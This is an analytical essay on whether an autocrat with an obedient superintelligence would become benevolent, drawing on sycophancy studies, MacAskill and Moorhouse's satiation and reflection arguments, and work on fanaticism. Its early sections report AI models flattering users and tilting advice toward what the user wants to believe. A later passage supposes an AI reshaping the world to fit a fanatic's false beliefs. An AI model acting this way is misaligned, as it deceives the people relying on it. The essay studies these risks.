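*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept up the pressure over five messages. Claude Fable 5.1 failed the sycophancy test in 190 of 386 conversations, but in only 28 when instructed to put factual accuracy first. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause failures, so these are not everyday rates. Models given this instruction also tended to become cold and dismissive of users' feelings, which might make a ruler less inclined to consult them.

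A model can adapt to a user's views even if the user never states them. *AI Pandering* describes an audit in which simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations.

These are faults of current systems, and the results for Opus 5 and for the accuracy instruction suggest that developers can reduce them. A ruler who wanted frank advice could probably get it. But people in the experiments preferred the flattering AI, and a ruler could choose one too.

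### A model of an adviser that tilts its advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than the person it advises. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the person feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

Suppose half of a ruler's policies are popular, and his AI describes all of those and half of the unpopular ones as popular. A naive ruler believes every favorable report, while a sophisticated ruler knows that only two in three are right, since 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. The sophisticated ruler is less deceived, but he still can't tell which of the praised policies are unpopular. Egorov and Sonin find that sophistication can even make the AI's messages less informative, although it helps the ruler interpret them.

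The distortion matters most when someone doesn't already believe what he wants to believe. Flattery adds little if a ruler is already sure that his people love him, but if he wants to believe it and has begun to have doubts, flattery may remove a doubt that could have led him to reform. In the model, better-informed people get less distorted advice, so a ruler whose ministers are afraid to speak would also get worse advice from his AI.

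### An adviser that the ruler controls

Even if an AI adviser were perfectly honest, there would be a deeper problem, because an intent-aligned adviser serves its ruler's aims. If the ruler wants above all to keep power, the adviser has reason to question that aim only if he also wants to know whether it is mistaken. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, not whether their values are wrong.

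MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that a ruler would quickly accept arguments that might take him ages of reflection to appreciate. They compare persuading him to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A superintelligence might teach far better than that comparison suggests, but the ruler would have to want to learn.

A ruler could retrain or replace an AI adviser that became inconvenient, and he might do so without meaning to surround himself with flattery. Suppose he tries a new version each month and keeps whichever he finds more helpful. If he finds criticism slightly unhelpful each time, after a few years he will have an adviser that never criticises him, and he may believe it agrees with him because he is right.

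The Roman philosopher Seneca had a better chance than most to shape an autocrat's values. He began tutoring Nero when the boy was about 11, and stayed on as his adviser after Nero became emperor at 16. Seneca also wrote him an essay in praise of mercy. Historians generally think that Seneca and Burrus, who commanded the imperial guard, kept the early years of the reign fairly well governed. But in 59 Nero had his mother killed, and according to the historian Tacitus, Seneca wrote the letter that justified it to the Senate. Seneca lost his influence after Burrus died in 62, and in 65 Nero ordered him to kill himself.

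A ruler can also tolerate criticism without giving up any power. The seventh-century Chinese emperor Taizong kept a minister, Wei Zheng, who openly criticised him for years. When Wei died, Taizong mourned him as a mirror that had shown him his own faults. Taizong probably governed better because of the criticism, but he remained an absolute monarch.

An AI could be franker with its ruler than Seneca was with Nero, but it would have less power to pressure him. Nero needed Seneca's ally Burrus because soldiers obeyed Burrus. An intent-aligned AI would not use soldiers to make its ruler listen, even if it commanded all of them.

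### Giving AI a character of its own

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill favours building AI that falls between one that, like a hammer, only extends its user's will and one that acts entirely on its own goals. Such an AI would refuse some orders and have broad, uncontroversial concern for others. If someone brought it an ethical dilemma, it would help them reflect on their values instead of only working out what they wanted at that moment. MacAskill does not want it to promote a particular ethical theory, such as Kant's.

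An AI like this could help with the first two steps. It would raise ethical questions that a ruler had not asked, and disagree with him unless he had managed to prevent it. But the eight-week experiment suggests that gentle hints would have little effect. A frank conversation would probably have more, if he agreed to one.

An AI's refusals could restrain a ruler without changing his mind. If it would not fire on protesters or help anyone seize power, it would check him as soldiers do when they refuse such orders. MacAskill lists constitutional crises and attempted seizures of power among the highest-stakes cases for AI conduct. But an AI that refused these orders would not be the fully intent-aligned, completely obedient AI that the scenario assumes.

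The main safety objection is that an AI with its own idea of a good outcome might try to take power to bring it about. An AI without goals has no such motive. It is also easier to monitor, because any sign of a goal would show that something had gone wrong. MacAskill calls this "a great argument" but is not sure that it works. Since AI learns from text by people who have goals, he thinks it may pick up some goal anyway, so it could be safer to supply a good one. He also worries that training an AI to obey any order might teach it to imitate the kind of person who would obey any order, such as a psychopath. He thinks only evidence can settle the question.

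People also disagree about who should choose the AI's character. A handful of employees at a few companies now choose it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that many people dislike the idea of an AI that tries to improve them, and would like it even less if its designers held a philosophy they rejected. An autocrat has the same objection and much more power to act on it. If his own engineers build the AI, he can tell them to build it without refusals. The proposal could restrain him only if someone else built the AI and he could not retrain it, or if he had accepted its character before he understood what it would refuse.

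### From volunteers to rulers

The volunteers in these experiments chose to take part, usually for pay, and gained nothing by holding on to their opinions. A ruler may never agree to the conversation, and he could lose his freedom or his family's fortune if he acts on the AI's advice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 groups of people, defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. This suggests that few kinds of people are immune to AI persuasion, but none of the groups consisted of people who would lose power if they changed their minds.

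The AI's advantage over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Rulers know a great deal about holding power, but a superintelligence would know more, and it could talk to a ruler for years instead of 14 minutes. The size of the effects in today's experiments is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with a willing ruler. The experiments are more informative about the obstacles that come before and after persuasion, because those depend on people rather than on how clever the AI is.

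The results on flattery probably apply to rulers more directly. People don't need special circumstances to enjoy being agreed with, and a ruler is freer than the volunteers were to choose an adviser who agrees with him. He also has less need to repair his quarrels, because the people he has wronged cannot easily leave or fight back.

An average persuasion rate also can't be used to predict whether AI would change a particular ruler's mind. If AI persuades 48% of a policy's opponents, a campaign that reaches a million of them changes a country's politics. But an autocracy has one ruler, and if he is among the other 52%, the AI's success with other people doesn't help his citizens.

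## Arguments that abundance and reflection would make a ruler benevolent

According to the satiation argument, a ruler whom no adviser could persuade might still become generous, because he would run out of things to want for himself. His terminal values would not have to change, but he would already have to care a little about other people. According to the more ambitious reflection argument, good advice would improve his terminal values too.

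### How a slight kindness could give away a fortune

People satisfy most of their desires for themselves fairly quickly. A second palace adds less to its owner's life than the first, and a fiftieth adds almost nothing. Desires to help others fade more slowly, because there is nearly always someone else to help. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that someone with even a weak preference for promoting the good would want to spend almost everything on it if he were rich enough.

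A simple formula for a ruler's satisfaction shows why:

ln(c) + w(W − c)

Here W is his wealth, c is what he spends on himself, and w is the value he places on each unit he gives away. With ln(c), each doubling of his own spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. The second term is linear, so the millionth unit he gives away matters to him as much as the first.

An extra unit spent on himself adds about 1/c to the ruler's utility, where c is the amount he already spends on himself, while a unit given away adds w. He therefore spends on himself until c = 1/w and gives away the rest. If w is 0.001, he stops at 1,000 units.

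| Wealth | Spent on himself | Given away | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

The ruler is equally kind in every row. Up to a wealth of 1,000 he gives nothing and looks completely selfish, so a ruler's past selfishness is weak evidence about what he would do with a superintelligence. The result also barely depends on how kind he is. If w were ten times smaller, a ruler with 1,000,000 would keep 10,000 and still give away 99%.

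But this argument works only if w is above zero. In his own essay for Forethought, Davidson writes that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. A ruler whom nobody can punish can always get away with it. If he was kind only because he needed other people's cooperation, his w is zero and he gives away nothing, however rich he becomes.

His concern for others may also fade as he helps more of them. If the second term were w × ln(W − c), he would give away about 0.1% of his wealth whether he had 2,000 or a million. That is far less than 99.9%, but it might be enough for his citizens. In the earlier illustration of a strike, decent provision for everyone cost only 0.04% of output once output had risen a thousandfold.

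### Monuments, ideology and rank

The second term in the formula need not be kindness. If the ruler wants statues of himself, and each one pleases him as much as the last, he spends 999,000 on statues. MacAskill and Moorhouse list similar wants that wealth might never satisfy, including shrines to one's own image, galaxies owned as collector's items, and thousands of blissful copies of oneself. They accept that most resources would go to whichever wants fade most slowly, but see no guarantee that those wants would be altruistic.

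Slight altruism is enough to make a ruler generous only if he has no stronger linear want. Suppose each unit spent on statues is worth 0.0011 to him, and each unit spent on other people is worth 0.001. Every spare unit is then worth slightly more to him when spent on statues, so he keeps 909 units for himself, spends the other 999,091 on statues and gives nothing away, although he cares about people almost as much as he cares about statues.

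Citizens would be safer if the ruler had a limited wish for their welfare that he could completely satisfy. Suppose he wants everyone in his country to have food, housing and medicine, and this costs 400, or 0.04% of his wealth. Spending the 400 on statues instead would be worth 0.44 to him, about as much as a 55% rise in his spending on himself. If he values universal provision more than that, he pays for it and builds slightly fewer statues. His citizens then live decently, and he still spends more than 99% of his wealth on statues.

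A ruler might have an ideology that no amount of wealth would satisfy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, argues that moral wants are generally harder to satisfy than selfish ones. Most selfish people would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two, but a fanatic may never consider his victory complete. A fanatical ruler who grew richer would then spend a larger share of his wealth on his cause. But the paper suggests that China's and Russia's territorial ambitions may be possible to satisfy, because both focus on land they claim historically, though neither country would necessarily stop once it had that land.

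Wealth may also fail to satisfy the desire for rank, since one person can rise only if another falls. In a forum comment, Althaus agrees that contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. A ruler with no foreign equals would already have won most of these contests. He could let his citizens become very rich and still rank far above them, but he would lose that rank if he let them elect someone to govern him.

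A ruler who gives away 99.9% of his wealth does not give up the same share of his power, because he still decides who receives the money and can stop paying. The satiation argument is therefore a reason to expect him to provide for people's material needs better, and perhaps to allow personal freedoms that do little to weaken his control, but not to share power.

### What billionaires give away

Billionaires can already buy nearly anything on sale, so their giving is a partial test of the satiation argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires have a combined wealth of about $16 trillion. At a 5% return after inflation, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Across the population, richer people do not give a noticeably larger share, and within rich countries they may give a smaller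 one. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that even enormous wealth would not make people much more altruistic.

The 6% is a rough estimate because total giving by billionaires is hard to measure, as MacAskill (2025) explains in a note in *Better Futures*, the collected series that includes the essay. It is based on an estimate that people worth more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they are assumed to have given about a quarter of the money. The result would be different if billionaires gave a larger or smaller share of their wealth than the rest of the group.

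More importantly, the 6% is a share of income. Billionaires probably reinvest most of what they earn, so gifts may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. If they mean to give their savings away later, the 6% understates their generosity. If they are saving to keep control of their companies, the figure may be about right, and their behaviour suggests that wealth does not satisfy the wish for control.

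Unlike a secure ruler, a billionaire has competitors, and a gift can earn him a good reputation or a museum wing named after him. A ruler with no competitors might feel less need to accumulate wealth, but he would also have less need to impress anyone. New technology would give both more ways to spend money on themselves, such as paying to live for centuries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find 6% discouraging because they ask whether most of the world's future resources would go to good ends. The figure is encouraging for a citizen who wants a home and a doctor, because a ruler who spent 6% of total output on his people would be spending 150 times the cost of decent provision in the strike illustration.

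### The reflection argument

Wealth would let a ruler afford more without necessarily changing what he wants. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming wealthy or powerful. A comment under *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier forum post by Althaus, quotes him. People who still expect a ruler's values to improve usually argue that reflection would improve them.

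MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from the observation that many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. A superintelligence could correct both kinds of mistake. It might also be far better at ethics than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that they can barely do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of what he would believe after millions of years of thought, each starting from different assumptions.

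How a ruler would act on the results of reflection depends on the sense in which he wants to do good. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a woman, Alice, who helps the poor because she thinks that is best. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch, which philosophers would call wanting the good *de dicto* (whatever it turns out to be). Or she might go on helping the poor because that was what she cared about all along, which they would call wanting it *de re* (the particular thing she has in mind). Good advice could completely change the aims of a ruler who wants to do whatever is right, but one who wants national greatness, and happens to think it right, would go on pursuing it after learning that he was mistaken.

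MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are closer to the second ruler. People rarely act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality and eager to learn more. They like certain things, including their own power, and want more of them.

### Why a ruler might not follow where reflection leads

A ruler may not want open-ended reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea confusing, expect their views to survive it, or dislike how alien they might become. A ruler who considers his convictions the best part of himself might see a process that could remove them as a kind of death.

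The ruler may also limit the AI's reflection to conclusions he likes. He could tell it to treat a holy book as true, or to put his nation's interests first, and never to question those starting points. He could also limit it less obviously, through the question he asks. If he asks how the party can best serve the people, the AI may spend a thousand simulated years reflecting and produce excellent plans for schools and hospitals, but it will not recommend free elections, because the question assumes that the party stays in charge.

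Even a ruler who reflects freely may not act on the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably buy the present anyway. A ruler might likewise accept that a wiser version of himself would give up the throne and still leave it to his son. If he cares only about himself, he can use the same superhuman reasoning to work out what is best for him.

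These objections are guesses about psychology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no experiments to support them. Secure rulers have sometimes changed their aims. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga, on India's east coast, in about 261 BCE. In an inscription, he expressed remorse for the 100,000 people killed there and the many more who died or lost their homes. He promoted kindness and religious tolerance for the rest of his reign. We know of his remorse mainly from his own inscriptions, which were also propaganda. He did not give Kalinga back, and in the inscription about his remorse he also warned the forest peoples that he still had the power to punish them. If the inscriptions are sincere, his aims changed, but he did not share power.

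Reflection could also help a cruel ruler who wishes he were not cruel. Althaus notes in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people with malevolent traits do not endorse their urges and would remove them if they could. Others endorse theirs and regard empathy as a weakness. He does not know how many are in each group.

### Whether there is a right answer to find

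Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover the moral truth and explain it to the ruler. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the truth would seem strange to most people and might demand a lot of them. If moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, a ruler who suspects what he would learn has a reason not to ask. Otherwise, he could learn the truth and carry on as before, like the many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

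Anti-realists think there are no such truths. On one version of this view, what is good from a ruler's point of view depends on what he would want after reflecting in the way he prefers. His conclusions are then more likely to motivate him, because his reflection starts from his own wishes, but there is less reason to think his citizens would like them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

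This disagreement matters less to a ruler's citizens than to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who set a very high standard. On their view, two utilitarians who disagreed about which experiences were best could each think the other had wasted most of the universe. Citizens who want the secret police to stop torturing people need much less, because many different moral theories could lead a ruler to conclude that he should stop the torture.

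Sharing power is a harder case, because serious moral theories disagree about it. A sincere ruler with no false beliefs could conclude either that his people have a right to govern themselves or that they will be happiest if he and his AI stay in charge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in everyone coming to agree. If many people hold some power, a minority who care deeply about a cause can offer the others something in return for supporting it. Suppose only one of ten governors cares how prisons treat inmates, and she cares a great deal. She could give the others money or land in return for improving their prisons, and all ten would be better off. A reformer can't make such a trade with a single ruler, because he already owns whatever the reformer might offer him. MacAskill and Moorhouse name concentration of power as one of the main obstacles to a good outcome through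 trade.

### Why fanatics may resist reflection

One proposal for making a ruler's AI safer is preference idealization, in which the AI would do what the ruler would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more like the person he wishes to be. Althaus and colleagues argue that this may not help if he is a fanatic. A fanatic who believes he already has the word of God sees nothing to improve, and the person he wishes to be may be more devout and unyielding than he is now. Even after this process, he might still want what he wanted at the start, including eternal punishment for his enemies.

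Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocracy who obtains a superintelligence in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. This would be agony for him. An AI that cared about his interests might decide to spare him and make the world match his beliefs instead, since his choices so far give it little evidence that he wants to know the truth.

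Many people who are not fanatics share such attitudes to evidence. Althaus and colleagues cite research in which about 20% of people in Western societies leaned against the idea that beliefs should follow evidence. In the World Values Survey, more than 90% of Pakistanis and more than half of Iranians said that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Many people who give that answer are tolerant and peaceful, so it shows only that some initial views are hard to change with evidence.

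Few autocracies today have fanatical rulers. Althaus and colleagues count three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output. They say China's leaders have replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy. Their argument about fanatics therefore does not apply to most autocrats, but the few it does apply to could do terrible harm. Althaus and colleagues estimate that fanatics of all kinds were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800.

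### Whether fanatics can change

The best reply is that fanaticism often rests on false factual beliefs. Nazis believed that Jews were conspiring against Germany, and Stalin's police claimed to be uncovering vast networks of traitors. In experiments, AI has weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a ruler who stopped believing in such plots would lose his stated reason for killing people.

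How much correcting a ruler's false beliefs would reduce his hatred depends on whether the beliefs cause the hatred or result from it. Althaus and colleagues think that people often hold false beliefs because they want to, and look for material that justifies them. Some ideologies also make their followers hard to correct. Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge taught that their organisation could not make mistakes. Someone who believes this can dismiss any contrary evidence as a trick.

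Still, many fanatics have reformed, and Althaus and colleagues warn against treating them as irredeemable. Aimen Dean joined a Saudi study group so strict that it banned *The Smurfs*, and he later swore allegiance to Osama bin Laden. He then turned against al-Qaeda and spied on it for British intelligence. Cardiff University's *Extremism and the Good Life* argues that leaving an extremist movement requires a great ethical sacrifice, so arguments cannot reach people who are not at least slightly willing to make it. Followers like Dean risk losing their friends and sense of purpose, and a ruler would also have to face what he had done to thousands of people.

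Whole movements have changed too, but often under pressure. In 1890, after years of coercion by the American government, the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced that God had told him to end polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Germany and Japan accepted democracy after losing a war. The Chinese Communist Party abandoned Mao's policies only after he died. These cases show that even doctrines people consider sacred can change, but a ruler with a superintelligence might never be coerced, lose a war, or die.

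An adviser could try to use a fanatic's certainty to get him to reflect. Althaus and colleagues suggest telling him that if he is right, more knowledge can only vindicate him. He might then agree to a fair process of reflection because he is sure it will prove him right. They add that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into their beliefs, so the process would have to be hard to manipulate, and nobody has yet designed one that is.

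Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested in a thought experiment that a terrorist group wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to include the whole world in deciding what the superintelligence should do. Althaus and colleagues reply that the group could steal the technology. An autocrat would not even need to steal it, because he can order engineers to build it without becoming any wiser himself, just as Stalin got nuclear weapons without understanding physics.

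### Entrenching first and reflecting later

A ruler who would eventually become benevolent might make his rule permanent first. When he first gains a superintelligence, his most urgent worry is probably that someone will take it from him. He can guard against that within hours by ordering the AI to obey only him and his chosen heirs, and to resist any attempt to change the order. Serious reflection would take longer, and he could easily put it off.

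The order of events can matter more than how likely a ruler is to change his mind. Suppose he has a 3% chance each year of coming to favour shared power. He then has a 78% chance of doing so within 50 years. But suppose that each year, if he has not yet changed his mind, there is also a 20% chance that he makes his rule irreversible. The chance that he changes his mind first is then only 13%, or 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.97 × 0.80). If the yearly chance of making his rule irreversible were 2%, he would change his mind first 61% of the time.

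These figures treat all rulers alike, but the rulers who most need to reflect may leave the least time for it. A ruler with doubts has a reason to wait before doing anything permanent. According to Althaus and colleagues, fanatics want to lock in their current values because they are certain of them. A fanatic who fears that old age or clever arguments could weaken his faith might even order the AI to ignore any later request he makes for mercy towards unbelievers.

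The satiation argument also depends on when the ruler fixes his budget. The ruler in the table gives away nothing until his wealth passes 1,000. If he writes a permanent budget when he has 500, he sets aside nothing for anyone else, and the AI may still be enforcing that budget when he has a million. A far-sighted ruler would write a budget that gives away more as he gets richer, but he has to think of this while he is still poor enough to want everything for himself.

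An autocrat may also be easier to bargain with before he controls a superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that while people still want ordinary goods, others can satisfy them with fairly few resources. Once people are very rich, only their unlimited wants remain, and no offer is large enough to satisfy those. An autocrat might therefore agree early on to share control of a superintelligence in return for his safety, a fortune and an honoured place in history. Once he controlled it alone, he could secure his own safety and wealth and order historians to honour him, so he would have less reason to accept the deal.

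### What a ruler would have to leave open

MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that has not settled on a final goal but can still guide itself towards a very good one. It would probably have many moral views flourishing within it, make its major decisions after careful thought, and keep many possible futures open. An autocracy could meet some of these conditions without sharing power. For a later change of heart to make a difference, its ruler would have to leave several things open:

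- The AI's orders. If he has told it never to accept new rules, even from him, his change of heart will have no effect.
- Honest disagreement. He needs an adviser he has not retrained to agree with him, and accurate records of what his government has done.
- People who think differently. He can free a prisoner after 20 years but cannot bring back a dead one. If his schools have taught only one doctrine for a century, there may be nobody left to argue for another.
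- The succession. An heir who must keep every rule cannot correct his predecessor's mistakes.

None of this would let anyone overthrow him, so a secure ruler could do it at little risk to himself. He might refuse anyway if he wanted his laws to outlast him.

Leaving the rules open to change also has a danger, because a kind ruler may be followed by a cruel one. He may therefore want to make some protections permanent. Althaus and colleagues suggest that the most important provision for a world with advanced AI might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on anyone against their will. A ruler could make that ban permanent and still leave other questions, such as whether to hold elections, to his successors.

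MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A ruler might suspend elections for ten years and order the AI to restore them afterward unless an assembly he did not appoint voted to extend the suspension. The order would only be a reminder unless he was unable to cancel it, in which case he would already have begun to share power.
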